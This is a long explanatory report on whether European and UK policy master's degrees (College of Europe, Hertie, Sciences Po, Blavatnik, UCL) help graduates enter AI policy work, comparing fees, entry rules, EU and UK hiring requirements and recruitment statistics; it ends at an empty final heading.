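# European master's degrees as a route into EU and UK AI policy work

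## The jobs and the degrees that are said to lead to them

A policy master's is a one- or two-year postgraduate degree in public policy, public administration, European affairs or international affairs. Europeans have long used it to get jobs in ministries, the EU institutions and the organisations that try to influence them. AI policy is a newer field of work in much the same places. People in the field write, negotiate and enforce rules for artificial intelligence, or advise those who do. Much of this work happens in Brussels, where the EU made the AI Act, its main law on the technology, and in London, where the British government runs an institute for testing advanced AI models.

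A master's takes one or two years, and the student gives up the salary those years would have brought in. Tuition ranges from nothing to nearly £55,000 before scholarships. In return, the student hopes for a better chance at a job in AI policy. Whether the degree is worthwhile depends a good deal on which job the student wants. People in AI policy include lawyers who write guidance for companies selling chatbots, engineers who test models for dangerous abilities, and parliamentary assistants for whom AI is one of many subjects. There is no obvious reason why one degree should suit them all. The student could also use the time and money for a technical degree (computer science, machine learning, engineering, statistics or a related field), a law degree, or a year of work.

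No known study isolates the effect of a policy master's on AI policy careers. Where graduates do well, it may be because the programmes admitted people who would have done well anyway.

### The employers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that implements and enforces the AI Act. It employs more than 125 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Its strongest powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. The office can evaluate these models, demand information from their developers and investigate possible infringements, and the Commission can impose sanctions. Staff also draw up codes of practice with developers and outside experts, and write guidelines on applying the law.

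Enforcement is only part of the AI Office's work, though. One of its six units is called AI Safety and another Regulation and Compliance. Judging by their names, the other four deal mostly with research, innovation and useful applications, so a job at the office can also mean helping hospitals or small firms adopt AI.

Elsewhere in the Commission, officials tend to work on AI as part of another subject, such as competition, health or employment. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and national governments then amend and pass them. For example, the Commission proposed the "AI omnibus", a set of changes to the AI Act, in November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Members' assistants, political group advisers and permanent committee officials support such negotiations for the Parliament, while civil servants in national ministries and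 in each country's mission to the EU do so for the governments. National authorities also apply parts of the Act, so some of the jobs are in Berlin, Dublin or Warsaw rather than Brussels.

In London the lead department is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Like civil servants in other UK departments, its policy officials advise ministers and prepare strategies and legislation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and studies their risks, is part of DSIT but looks more like a research organisation. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI invites applications from researchers, engineers, policy analysts and "operators", and offers technical staff and others access to several frontier models before release. It hires for technical and non-technical roles through separate processes, with stricter nationality rules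 for the non-technical ones.

Outside government, think tanks such as the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels or the Ada Lovelace Institute in London publish research and proposals for officials to use. Campaign groups press for particular rules. AI companies and their trade associations employ policy teams who answer consultations, meet officials and work out what a new law will require of the business. Most of these organisations employ far fewer people than a government, and each sets its own hiring criteria.

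### Five schools

The College of Europe is the most specialised of the five in the EU itself. According to Youth for Europe, it offers seven residential master's degrees, each lasting a ten-month academic year, to about 500 students on campuses in Bruges, Natolin (a district of Warsaw) and Tirana. The degree closest to general policy work is European Political and Governance Studies, which is taught in English and French, according to the College's *Why choose European Political and Governance Studies?* Most of the compulsory teaching covers EU politics, law and economics. The largest item on the College's *Compulsory courses* list is a 50-hour simulation in which students negotiate an EU legislative proposal. No compulsory course is about AI or digital policy, but there are optional ones. In 2024–25 the options included a 30-hour course on EU digital policy, *Les politiques numériques dans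 l'Union européenne*, and the College has also offered a course on digital diplomacy that covers the AI Act.

The College of Europe's *Fees* for 2026–27 are €30,000 in Bruges, €29,000 in Natolin and €27,000 in Tirana, and they stay the same for 2027–28. They include a room and most meals, so the fair comparison is with tuition plus living costs elsewhere. The College advertises "a large number" of full and partial scholarships without giving a figure. Unusually, its *Academic Requirements* ask for an existing master's, or a final degree with at least 240 European (ECTS) credits, which is four years of full-time study. A standard three-year bachelor's gives 180. Bachelor's graduates can still apply if they show a strong qualification in the subject, but for many students the College will be a second master's, and its cost will come on top of the first.

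The Hertie School, a private university in Berlin, offers two policy degrees and one partly technical degree. All three take two years and are taught in English. The Master of Public Policy (MPP) covers the policy process, economics, statistics, law and public management. One directory entry, *Master of Public Policy*, lists no AI course. The Master of International Affairs (MIA) allows a specialisation in European governance, with a mentoring programme through the school's Jacques Delors Centre.

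The third degree is a Master of Science that Hertie started in 2020 as Data Science for Public Policy. The German academic exchange service (DAAD) now lists it under a longer title, *Master of Data Science and AI for Public Policy*. Its technical core consists of five compulsory courses in mathematics, data structures and algorithms, machine learning, causal inference and the practice of data science, according to the Hertie School's *Master of Data Science for Public Policy*. Students also take policy, law and economics, and in the second year they study how to govern data and AI. The school admits people from social science as well as technical backgrounds, but 30% of the admission score depends on evidence of quantitative or technical ability.

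Hertie School's *Tuition and fees* lists the same price for all three degrees, €9,625 a semester. DAAD lists the data science degree at €9,875 a semester for 2026–27, which is probably the newer figure and would bring the full two years to €39,500. About half of the students get money from the school. An older Hertie School post on financial aid put the reductions at 10% to 75% of tuition. According to My GUIDE's *Master of Public Policy (MPP)*, MPP applicants who met the early deadline for 2026 entry automatically got a tuition waiver, but the page does not give the waiver's size.

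Sciences Po in Paris also awards a two-year Master in Public Policy, but students there choose a "policy stream" and must take its courses as well as a common core. TopUniversities lists economics, law, management, ethics and digital humanities in that core. One stream is Digital, New Technology and Public Policy, which Bocconi University's *Sciences Po-Bocconi Double Degree* lists as an English-language option. Students who choose this stream must therefore study technology policy, while most others study little or none. The stream has courses on the economics and regulation of new technologies and no technical entry requirement, according to *UK / EU Policy Master's Options*, an unsigned table from around the 2024–25 admissions round that covers 31 degrees.

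Sciences Po sets tuition for students from the European Economic Area by the income of the household that supports them. For a related degree in international affairs, Mastersportal's *International Affairs (Dual Degree with Luigi Bocconi University) Master at Sciences Po* lists fees from €0 to €20,640 a year for these students. Everyone else pays the top rate. Students from outside the EU can compete for the school's main award for them, described in scholars4dev's *Emile Boutmy Scholarships for Non-EU Students at Sciences Po*.

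The 12-month Master of Public Policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government has the highest list price of the degrees covered here, at £54,650 for entry in 2027–28, excluding living costs. British and foreign students pay the same fee. The University of Oxford's *Master of Public Policy (MPP)* lists 2 December 2026 as the final application deadline for that year. The core is a general education in government, with modules on moral philosophy, economics, politics, law and the use of evidence. The 2025–26 curriculum had no core module on AI or technology, though cybersecurity has been an option. Students can write about AI in a 4,500-word policy report at the end of the course, which may be based on a placement of at least six weeks with a government department, think tank or similar host.

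In recent years, 90% of students at the Blavatnik School of Government had a full or partial scholarship, and at least 75% had a full one, according to the school's *Funding your future at Oxford*. A German or British applicant's chances may be lower, because many of the named awards go to people from particular countries, such as Nigeria, Brazil or Chile, and the British government's Chevening scheme covers no EU member state. The Clarendon scholarships and the school's own Public Service Scholarships are open more widely.

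University College London's Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP) runs five Master of Public Administration (MPA) programmes. The one relevant to AI policy, described in Postgraduate Studentships' *Advance Your Career with a UCL MPA*, is Digital Technologies and Policy; the others cover climate, development, health and cities. Its core modules include foundations in digital technologies and "Emerging Dilemmas in Digital Technology Policy", so a larger share of the compulsory teaching is about technology than at Bruges or Oxford. Students also do a group or individual project with partners from policy, industry or research. According to an older UCL help page, the MPAs take one year full-time or two years part-time. UCL offers scholarships. The £22,900 fee in TopUniversities' *Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy MSc* is for a separate online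 degree from the same department, not the MPA.

| Degree | Length, language | List price, whole degree | Usual entry requirement | Compulsory AI or technology content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College of Europe, European Political and Governance Studies | 10 months; English and French | €30,000 with room and most meals | Master's or 240 ECTS; strong bachelor's possible | None |
| Hertie MPP or MIA | 2 years; English | €38,500 | Bachelor's | None among the MPP's listed courses |
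| Hertie MSc, data science | 2 years; English | €39,500 | Bachelor's, with some quantitative ability | Five technical courses, plus data and AI governance |
| Sciences Po MPP, digital stream | 2 years; English | €0 to €41,280 by income (EEA); €41,280 (others) | Bachelor's (180 ECTS) | The stream's own courses |
| Blavatnik MPP | 12 months; English | £54,650 | First or strong upper second | None |
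| UCL MPA, Digital Technologies and Policy | 1 year, or 2 part-time; English | — | Upper second in a relevant subject | Core modules on digital technology and its policy |

### Degrees to compare them with

Some universities now put AI in the titles of their master's degrees. Leiden University's *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence (MSc)* is a specialisation within political science, and its career information is that of a political science degree. It covers how governments work, how to build an argument, and possible jobs ranging from legislative staff to law enforcement and speech writing. Paris School of AI's *Master's Degree AI & Society* costs €19,500 for 2026–27 if the student's household pays its taxes outside the EU. Cambridge uses the broader word "digital" in the title of the Bennett School of Public Policy's *MPhil in Digital Policy*, a nine-month master's for people already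 in, or entering, policy and technology careers.

A technical master's can be much cheaper. Université Côte d'Azur's *2026-2027 Tuition Fees* lists its MSc in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at €5,500 a year for international students. Two years at that rate would cost €11,000, well under a third of the price of Hertie's data science degree. Entry requirements are a more common obstacle than price. Even for a hybrid course such as École Polytechnique's *Data and Economics for Public Policy*, applicants are expected to have solid mathematics and some economics, which a typical politics graduate would have to learn first.

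The College of Europe's European Legal Studies department in Bruges also awards an LLM (a master's in law) in European law. The fee, campus and general admission rule are the same as for the politics degree, so a student who already has a law degree can choose between the two on content alone.

### What a degree could supply

A master's might improve someone's chances by giving them a formal qualification, useful skills, or a network and a name that recruiters recognise.

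The qualification matters when an employer screens applications on paper. If a vacancy requires a master's in any subject, one from Hertie meets the requirement as well as one from Oxford, regardless of price. Most policy degrees don't meet a requirement for a degree in law or computer science.

Skills are harder to compare because the courses teach such different ones. A student in Bruges practises finding a majority for a legislative text, while one on Hertie's data science course learns to train a model and check whether a policy caused an effect. Both skill sets could be useful at the AI Office, though probably in different roles. People can also learn some of these skills on the job. *Sciences Po Master in Public Policy* mentions classes that prepare students specifically for the AD5 competition, the open exam for entry-level permanent administrators in the EU institutions.

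Students at the College of Europe can build networks by living together for most of a year, and its graduates include Roberta Metsola, the President of the European Parliament. Nick Clegg, another graduate, later ran global affairs at Meta, but he had been the UK's deputy prime minister in between, so the diploma probably had little to do with his getting that job. Separating the value of a school's name from the ability of its students is a smaller version of the same problem. A recruiter who trusts the name may be trusting the admissions committee more than the teaching. Someone who won a place and turned it down would be just as able, but couldn't list the degree on their CV.

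## What employers formally require

None of the main official routes into EU or UK AI policy work currently requires a policy master's. The exam for permanent EU posts, the Commission's traineeship and the UK's graduate scheme all accept a first degree. The AI Office asked policy officers for a master's in 2024, but its large 2026 call was for lawyers, technologists and operations staff, not policy officers.

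### The exam for permanent EU posts

The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) opened the current AD5 competition in February 2026. EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) requires a university degree of at least three years, in any subject, but no work experience. Final-year students could also apply, as long as they received their diploma by 30 September.

Everyone sits the same tests, and only the tests decide the ranking:

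| Test | Language | Length | Pass mark | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | First | 20 questions, 35 minutes | 10/20 | 35% |
| Numerical reasoning | First | 10 questions, 20 minutes | 10/20 together with abstract | None |
| Abstract reasoning | First | 10 questions, 10 minutes | 10/20 together with numerical | None |
| EU knowledge | Second | 30 questions, 40 minutes | 15/30 | 25% |
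| Digital skills | Second | 40 questions, 30 minutes | 20/40 | 25% |
| Essay on EU matters | Second | 40 minutes | 5/10 | 15% |

A master's earns no points in this EPSO competition, though it could help indirectly. A year studying EU politics and law in Bruges should be good preparation for the EU knowledge test, but that test is only a quarter of the final score, and EPSO publishes its reading list about two months beforehand. The essay doesn't test factual knowledge, because candidates get the background documents in advance and again on the day. The digital skills test covers everyday matters such as finding information and staying safe online, so computer scientists have less of an advantage than its name suggests.

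A candidate's second language probably matters more than their degree subject, because the tests taken in that language make up 65% of the final score. Many continental Europeans can choose English as their second language, while an Irish candidate who takes the reasoning tests in English has to take the rest in French, Irish or another official language.

EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives the final number of applicants as 174,727. The reserve list has 1,490 places, so about 0.9% of applicants can succeed. Heinz (2026) had reported expectations of about 50,000 applicants, which would have made the share 3%. The last general AD5 competition, in 2019, drew a little over 22,000.

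The 0.9% is an average over everyone who applied, including people who will not turn up for the tests or have not prepared. A strong candidate's chances are better, though nobody can say by how much until EPSO publishes pass rates. Successful candidates join a reserve list from which institutions may recruit, but they still have to find a department with a vacancy.

EPSO has only just begun testing, which it split into two parts because of the number of applicants. Under its *Notice amending the notice of open competition* (2026), everyone takes the reasoning tests, and only those who pass take the others. EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026) gave the dates of the first part as 9 to 13 November 2026. EPSO (2026) plans the second part for 2027 but had set no dates as of early November. It will then rank candidates on the multiple-choice tests and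 mark the essays of roughly the top 2,235.

Applications closed in March 2026, so someone who starts a master's now will have to wait for the next competition, and the last gap was seven years. The next competition may also be different. *The EU weighs axing its exam board* (Vinocur, 2026) reported that the Commission was considering major changes to EPSO after a round that had proved "completely unmanageable". The Commission's wider review of its administration is due by the end of 2026, according to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission's civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*. Choosing a degree because it prepares students for the current exam would be unwise.

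### The Blue Book traineeship

The Blue Book traineeship, the Commission's paid five-month placement, also requires only a three-year degree in any subject. It runs twice a year, which makes it much easier to plan for than the AD5 competition. People who have worked in an EU institution for more than six weeks can't apply.

Assessors score applications for Commission traineeships, and the best go into a database, subject to national quotas. Commission departments then choose their trainees from the database. Because of the quotas, applicants compete for places in the database mainly with people from their own country, and a score high enough for one nationality may be too low for another.

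A master's reportedly earns points in the first stage regardless of the university's reputation. If so, one from a tuition-free public university counts as much at that stage as one from Hertie or Sciences Po. An official who reads the CV in the second stage may still care where the applicant studied. Most College of Europe students already have a master's or a four-year degree when they arrive, so the College's master's may earn them few extra points.

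### The AI Office in 2024 and 2026

The AI Office fills many of its posts with contract agents, and it recruits them in nearly the reverse order of the AD5 competition. Candidates first describe their background, then the office selects some of them, and those selected take a multiple-choice test if they haven't already passed one.

In December 2024 the European AI Office advertised for legal and policy officers. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) called these roles "social science profiles". Policy officers needed a master's in almost any relevant field and three years of experience in EU digital policy. A degree from any of the five schools could have met the education requirement, but a new graduate with no earlier career would have lacked the experience needed to apply.

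In its 2024 call for technology specialists, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office asked for one year of experience and a master's in computer science, engineering or another relevant field. On paper, graduates with a technical master's could apply two years sooner than those with a policy master's.

The next big call opened in July 2026 and closed on 8 September. The Commission expects to fill about 40 posts in 2027, if the budget allows, all of them to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) has profiles for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total.

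In this call, the office now expects lawyers and technologists to work on policy alongside their legal and technical work. Legal officers may help to develop "EU AI policy in general", and technology specialists contribute to policy on enforcement. But the call is mainly for two of the office's six units, and other EU bodies have looked for policy staff. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sought both legal and policy officers for its AI unit in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024).

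#### Openings for social scientists

The technology profile is broader than its name. It has ten sub-profiles, and the Commission names no required degree for any of them. Most are for people who build, test or secure AI systems, but a social scientist could fit at least three:

- Sociotechnical specialists study the effects of AI on society. The call names social scientists explicitly and asks for people who can design and run experiments, surveys and analyses.
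- Foresight and quantitative analysis experts forecast AI capabilities and adoption, study the economics of AI, or model how regulators and companies respond to each other's incentives.
- Risk-area specialists combine an understanding of AI with expertise in a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or threats to fundamental rights.

Auditors and project managers could also qualify if they have worked on AI systems or projects. Among the degrees described earlier, Hertie's data science course best matches the first two sub-profiles, because it teaches statistics, machine learning and causal inference. A politics degree with a few seminars on AI regulation would be a weak basis for applying to either. For technology specialists, knowledge of EU policy is only "an asset".

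Operations specialists prepare briefings, coordinate meetings and track dealings with AI companies, which is close to what many junior policy officials do. The Commission again names no degree subject, but it looks for experience in coordination or project management. It names public administration as a field of study only for the paralegal profile. That post is in a lower function group and requires a post-secondary diploma and two years of relevant experience, so a master's exceeds the education requirement.

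#### The legal officer rule

The Commission requires candidates for legal officer posts to have either a master's in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's in law and three years. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advert for a single legal officer post that summer, has the same rule. A master's therefore replaces one year of experience, but only if it is in law.

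| Degrees | Experience needed | Earliest application after the bachelor's |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's in law | 3 years | 3 years |
| Bachelor's in law, one-year master's in law | 2 years | 3 years |
| Bachelor's in law, two-year master's in law | 2 years | 4 years |
| Bachelor's in law, one-year policy master's | 3 years | 4 years |
| Bachelor's in law, two-year policy master's | 3 years | 5 years |
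| No law degree, policy or technical master's | — | Not eligible |

These figures assume that the student gains no relevant experience during the master's. A one-year law master's then saves no time, and the student pays tuition for a year in which the other candidate earns a salary. A policy master's delays the application by its full length. A politics graduate could in principle qualify with a master's in law, but many of those courses admit only law graduates.

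The experience must also be in EU digital legislation, competition law or product safety law, and include hands-on work such as compliance assessments or investigations. Candidates must have done that work for a public authority, or by advising or representing regulated companies. Two years at a law firm with technology clients would probably count, but writing think tank reports about the AI Act for the same period probably would not.

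### Requirements in London

The Fast Stream, the UK civil service's graduate leadership programme, requires at least a lower second-class degree (a 2:2) in any subject for most of its schemes. Some specialist schemes, such as the one for economists, also specify what applicants must have studied. Applicants to the generalist schemes don't need a master's.

Departments such as DSIT also advertise individual policy jobs, usually without requiring a degree. A panel typically scores candidates on examples of what they have done at work or elsewhere, such as making a difficult decision or persuading a sceptical colleague. A master's project for a government client might provide one or two examples, though a year in a junior policy job would probably provide more.

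For research and engineering posts, AISI looks mainly for evidence that the applicant can do the work, so a policy master's adds little. Its policy and operations posts, which it fills through a separate process, are closer to ordinary civil service jobs.

AISI can also hire some people without an open competition. UK departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, but the rules allow exceptions, such as temporary appointments and secondments. A contact at the institute could therefore matter more than it would elsewhere in Whitehall. But these exceptions are more useful for bringing in scarce specialists than for hiring recent policy graduates, who are not in short supply.

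### Citizenship, languages and visas

AD5 candidates and the AI Office's contract agents must be EU citizens, whatever degree they hold. A British graduate of the College of Europe who isn't also an EU citizen can't take either route, although the Blue Book traineeship has a limited number of places for non-EU citizens.

In the UK, British and Irish citizens can apply for most civil service jobs, as can Commonwealth citizens with the right to work there. Other EU citizens generally need settled or pre-settled status, which is mainly for people who lived in the UK before the end of 2020 and their families. If a German and an Indian both move to London in 2027 for UCL's MPA, each can apply for a Graduate visa afterwards and work for 18 months, but only the Indian meets the nationality rules for an ordinary policy job at DSIT. The German could work for a think tank or a company, or try for a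 technical post at AISI, where the rules are looser. Irish citizens can apply in both Brussels and London. So can Cypriots and Maltese who have the right to work in the UK, because they are also Commonwealth citizens.

Security vetting is another obstacle for people new to the UK, because officials usually want to check several years of UK residence and a one-year master's doesn't provide that.

Both the AD5 competition and the AI Office require a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. For the AD5 competition and the single legal officer post, this means C1 (advanced) and B2 (upper intermediate) on the European scale. English still counts as one of the two, but someone who speaks only English is ineligible. For such a person, the French gained from a year of studying in English and French in Bruges could be more useful than the politics.

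For AI Office posts, the Commission accepts only diplomas that an EU member state has issued or recognised, which can affect EU citizens who study in Britain. Someone with a bachelor's from Munich and a master's from Oxford already meets the general minimum with the Munich degree, but someone whose only law degree is British would need a member state to recognise it before becoming a legal officer.

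Nationality can also affect an EU citizen's chances. In its advert for the single legal officer post, the Commission strongly encouraged applications from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Poland. Italy, whose citizens made up 45.4% of AD5 applicants, is not among them. According to EconoTimes, a November 2025 decision lets the Commission go further after an assessment. It could, for example, prefer a candidate from an underrepresented country when two are about equally good, but it may not reserve posts for any nationality.

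These rules determine who may apply, but they give little indication of who gets the job. The AI Office keeps applications on file and contacts the "best matches" when a post becomes vacant, but it hasn't published how it compares qualified applicants. A hiring manager may well prefer an applicant with a master's, even for a post that doesn't require one. If most other applicants have a master's, a candidate with only a bachelor's could meet every condition and still never get an interview.

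## What figures on applicants, graduates and staff show

The UK's Fast Stream recommended 754 of its 72,691 applicants for appointment in 2025, or 1.0%, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025). That is close to the average odds in the AD5 competition. Success rates varied a great deal by undergraduate university, but hardly at all between STEM degrees (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and others.

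| Fast Stream applicants, 2025 | Applied | Recommended | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72,691 | 754 | 1.0% |
| First degree from Oxford or Cambridge | 2,425 | 114 | 4.7% |
| First degree from another Russell Group university | 23,757 | 448 | 1.9% |
| First degree from elsewhere | 42,565 | 179 | 0.4% |
| STEM degree | 38,850 | 438 | 1.1% |
| Non-STEM degree | 29,899 | 303 | 1.0% |
| Government Policy scheme (first choice) | 10,315 | 217 | 2.1% |

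The Russell Group is an association of 24 British research universities, including UCL. Oxford and Cambridge graduates were about eleven times as likely to succeed as applicants from outside the group. But applicants are counted under the university where they took their first degree, so someone with a bachelor's from Leicester and a master's from Oxford counts as a Leicester graduate. The figures therefore can't show what a master's at Oxford or UCL adds.

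Even the gap between undergraduates may have little to do with what Oxford and Cambridge teach. Both universities pick students with very high grades at school, and family background probably matters too. The success rate was 2.3% for applicants who went to fee-paying schools without a bursary, against 0.9% for those from non-selective state schools. It was 1.4% for applicants with a graduate parent and about half that for everyone else who answered the question. These groups overlap, since many applicants who studied at Oxford or Cambridge also went to a fee-paying school without a bursary and have a graduate parent.

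STEM and non-STEM applicants had similar success rates overall, but rates differed widely between schemes. The three schemes for economists, statisticians and operational researchers (who use mathematics to improve how organisations run) together recommended 143 people, or 4.9% of those who made one of them their first choice. The digital scheme recommended 1.0% and the cyber security scheme 0.2%. A quantitative degree therefore seems to help most when a scheme requires one and so excludes other applicants.

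Government Policy, the obvious scheme for a policy graduate, was also the largest, with 199 of the 676 vacancies. Its 2.1% success rate was twice the average, but the scheme covers all kinds of policy, so a place on it doesn't guarantee work on AI.

All these odds can change quickly. In 2024 the Fast Stream recommended 2.2% of applicants, and Government Policy 3.7%, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2024* (2024). Markson (2025) reported in *Fast Stream gets biggest ever number of applicants* that vacancies then fell from 915 to 676 while applications rose by 64% to a record. The Cabinet Office published the next round's results in September 2026 in *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2026), which is the better starting point for anyone about to apply.

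The selection method may also change. Civil Service World's *Civil service recruitment* (2026) reported in July that the government would review the Fast Stream and scrap "success profiles", the framework panels use to assess applicants. The new model is meant to emphasise skills and expertise. That might favour people with technical or legal training, but it is too early to tell.

### Age and experience in the Fast Stream

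The 2025 figures also give some indirect evidence on whether to study longer or start work. The success rate was 1.5% for applicants aged 21 to 23, 1.0% for those aged 24 to 26, and 0.8% for those aged 27 to 29. Many people with a two-year master's will be in the second group. This doesn't mean that a master's hurts, because older applicants differ in other ways and some have probably failed before. But the rate falls across all three groups, whereas one might expect it to rise in the mid-twenties if a master's greatly improved the odds.

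Working in the civil service first doesn't seem to help either. Existing civil servants had a success rate of 0.6%, against 1.1% for outsiders. In the Government Policy scheme the gap was larger, at 0.9% against 2.3%. Age explains part of the gap, since more than half of the internal applicants were 30 or older. Among people aged 21 to 23 the rates were nearly equal, at 1.6% for civil servants and 1.4% for outsiders, though the civil servants' rate is based on only 18 successful applicants.

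But the Fast Stream is only one way for people already in a department to advance. These statistics don't include junior officials who move into AI policy teams by applying for ordinary vacancies.

### What schools report about their graduates

The College of Europe gives a useful breakdown for one of its programmes. In December 2024 the College of Europe reviewed the online profiles of more than 1,100 of the programme's graduates and found them in these sectors:

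| Employer | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| EU institutions and bodies | 24.5% |
| National public sector, including diplomats | 23.9% |
| Consultancies and law firms | 11.7% |
| Universities and think tanks | 10.1% |
| International organisations | 8.8% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 6.4% |
| Other | 14.6% |

This is good evidence that the College's graduates often work in the kind of place where EU policy gets made, but weaker evidence about what will happen to next year's class. The review covered people at every stage of their careers, so some of the EU officials may have got their jobs decades ago under different rules. It also left out graduates without an online profile, who may be doing less well, although the College says its email surveys gave similar results. The breakdown by sector doesn't show how long graduates took to find a first job or whether they work on AI.

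The 24.5% is the share of these graduates who work for the EU, not the share of EU staff who went to the College. It amounts to about 270 people, while the EU institutions employ tens of thousands. No known dataset gives the degrees of AI Office staff, so it is unknown whether College graduates are common there.

On a page for prospective students, the College of Europe says that more than 75% of its students over the past five years have found "prestigious positions" at top international organisations, national institutions and private companies. It doesn't say how many graduates it asked or what counts as prestigious. The 75% could include almost any good job, so it doesn't help in judging the odds of getting one in AI policy.

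The Hertie School in Berlin surveyed its public policy alumni in 2025 and gives the results by sector, with a separate breakdown for the data science degree. The comparison is useful for anyone choosing between the two degrees, but it doesn't show how many graduates work on AI policy, because an official who enforces the AI Act and one who works on pensions are both in the public sector. The job titles are a little more informative. The school lists data scientists, digital strategy consultants and technology advisers alongside policy analysts for the data science degree. Public policy graduates have more traditional jobs, such as government official or adviser to an elected politician.

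Applicants to any of the five schools, including Sciences Po, the Blavatnik School and UCL, could ask the admissions office how many people from the last two classes went into AI or digital policy, what those people had done before the degree, and how many graduates didn't reply to the survey. A school with three graduates in AI or digital policy could probably put an applicant in touch with one of them, which would be more informative than a percentage.

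### Selection effects

All such figures are subject to selection effects, because some graduates would have done just as well without the degree. The Harvard Kennedy School, an American policy school, publishes enough detail to show this. Of its 649 graduates in 2024, 86% had settled by November, meaning that they had a job, were studying further, were running for office or weren't looking for work. Of those, 82% were employed, including 51% who had a new employer and 24% who had returned to their employer from before the degree.

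If a finance ministry gives an official a year's leave to study and she returns after graduating, the school's statistics count her as working in national government. They count a classmate who had never worked for a government and found a first job in one the same way. The degree may have helped the classmate enter government, where the official already worked. It might still have earned the official a promotion or a more interesting post, but the sector figures wouldn't show that.

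People like her can make up a large part of a class. In 2025, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, 249 of 607 graduates came from a master's for people in mid-career. The school found 34% of graduates in the public sector or international organisations. A 22-year-old with no experience can't treat that as a forecast, however carefully the school collected the data. (Its survey had a response rate of 67%, and staff filled some of the gaps from individual emails and public sources.)

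The same thing can happen in Europe without anyone going back to an old employer. Suppose a student arrives in Bruges with a first master's, three languages and a Commission traineeship, and a year later gets a job in the European Parliament. She might have got that job without the second master's. The fairest test would compare graduates with people who turned down a place or only just missed one. No known study has done this for AI policy.

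### Who got the early jobs

Information about the people hired so far is patchy, and most of it concerns prominent technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, names three early members of the AI Office's safety unit: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from AISI. AISI's best-known hires included Geoffrey Irving, from the AI company DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and by then also advised the prime minister on AI.

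All five had worked on AI or at a technology company before they joined, and none of their careers looks like a straight path from a general policy degree to a government AI team. These cases don't show that nobody with a policy master's gets in, because the article gives previous employers, not degrees, and a journalist naming "top hires" will naturally pick people with famous employers.

The totals are more encouraging for generalists. AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical, leaving roughly 160 others, or nearly two-thirds of the institute. Some of them will work in finance, security or recruitment, so the number of policy jobs is smaller. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in two rounds in 2024, and the office had more than 125 staff by the time of the article. These figures are from different dates, and some technical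 people may have joined in other ways, so they give only a rough idea of the split between technical and other staff.

Competition for technical and policy jobs is probably very different. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris. The AI Office can't match what AI companies pay. Its advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax, which the Irish MEP Michael McNamara said would count as good pay in almost any other sector. So salaries that put off machine learning engineers may be very attractive to policy graduates, which would mean more competition for the policy jobs.

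A job at one institution can also lead to one at the other. Grosse-Holz moved from London to Brussels, and at least two AI Office staff went the other way in 2025. Applicants may need patience or savings, because hiring at the AI Office took several months. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

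### What a master's would have to earn back

Suppose someone could start work in London now or first take the master's at the Blavatnik School, and that the degree would let them start one civil service grade higher. How long would the higher salary take to cover the cost?

A reasonable figure for the salary students give up is the £34,078 that a first-year Fast Streamer in London earned in 2025–26, according to *Retention and reward for the Fast Stream* by the FDA, a trade union for civil servants. After income tax at 20% and national insurance at 8% on earnings above £12,570, about £28,060 is left. Adding the £54,650 fee gives a total cost of about £82,700.

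That total excludes rent and food. The student would have to pay for them in either case, so adding them to the lost salary would count them twice. They would change the total only if living costs differed between Oxford and London. They still matter a great deal for cash flow, because the student has to pay for them without a salary.

UK departments set their own pay below the most senior grades, so the pay difference between one grade and the next varies by department. The table shows how many years after graduation the student would break even for three possible differences. It assumes that the graduate's pay advantage stays constant, and ignores pensions, student loans, interest and inflation.

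| Extra salary from the higher grade | Full fee | Half the fee | No fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 a year | 23 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| £8,000 a year | 14 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| £12,000 a year | 10 years | 6 years | 3 years |

A scholarship affects the total cost more than anything else the student can control, and the length of the course matters nearly as much. A second year of study costs at least another £28,060 in lost pay, so a two-year degree with no tuition fee is about as expensive as the Oxford degree at half price. UCL's part-time option could cost less than its fee suggests if the student can keep a job alongside it.

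The result also depends on what the student would otherwise be doing. The FDA says Fast Streamers earn less than people in the ordinary grades regarded as equivalent, so someone who turns down a post in one of those grades to study gives up more than £34,078.

The least certain assumption is that the graduate stays a grade ahead. Departments don't normally give people a higher grade for having a master's, and someone who started work a year earlier has a head start on promotion. If the higher grade pays £8,000 a year more, and the person who skipped the master's reaches it after three years in work, the graduate will by then have had two years of higher pay, worth about £11,500 after tax. That is less than half of the salary lost during the degree, before counting any tuition.

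## What career guides and practitioners advise

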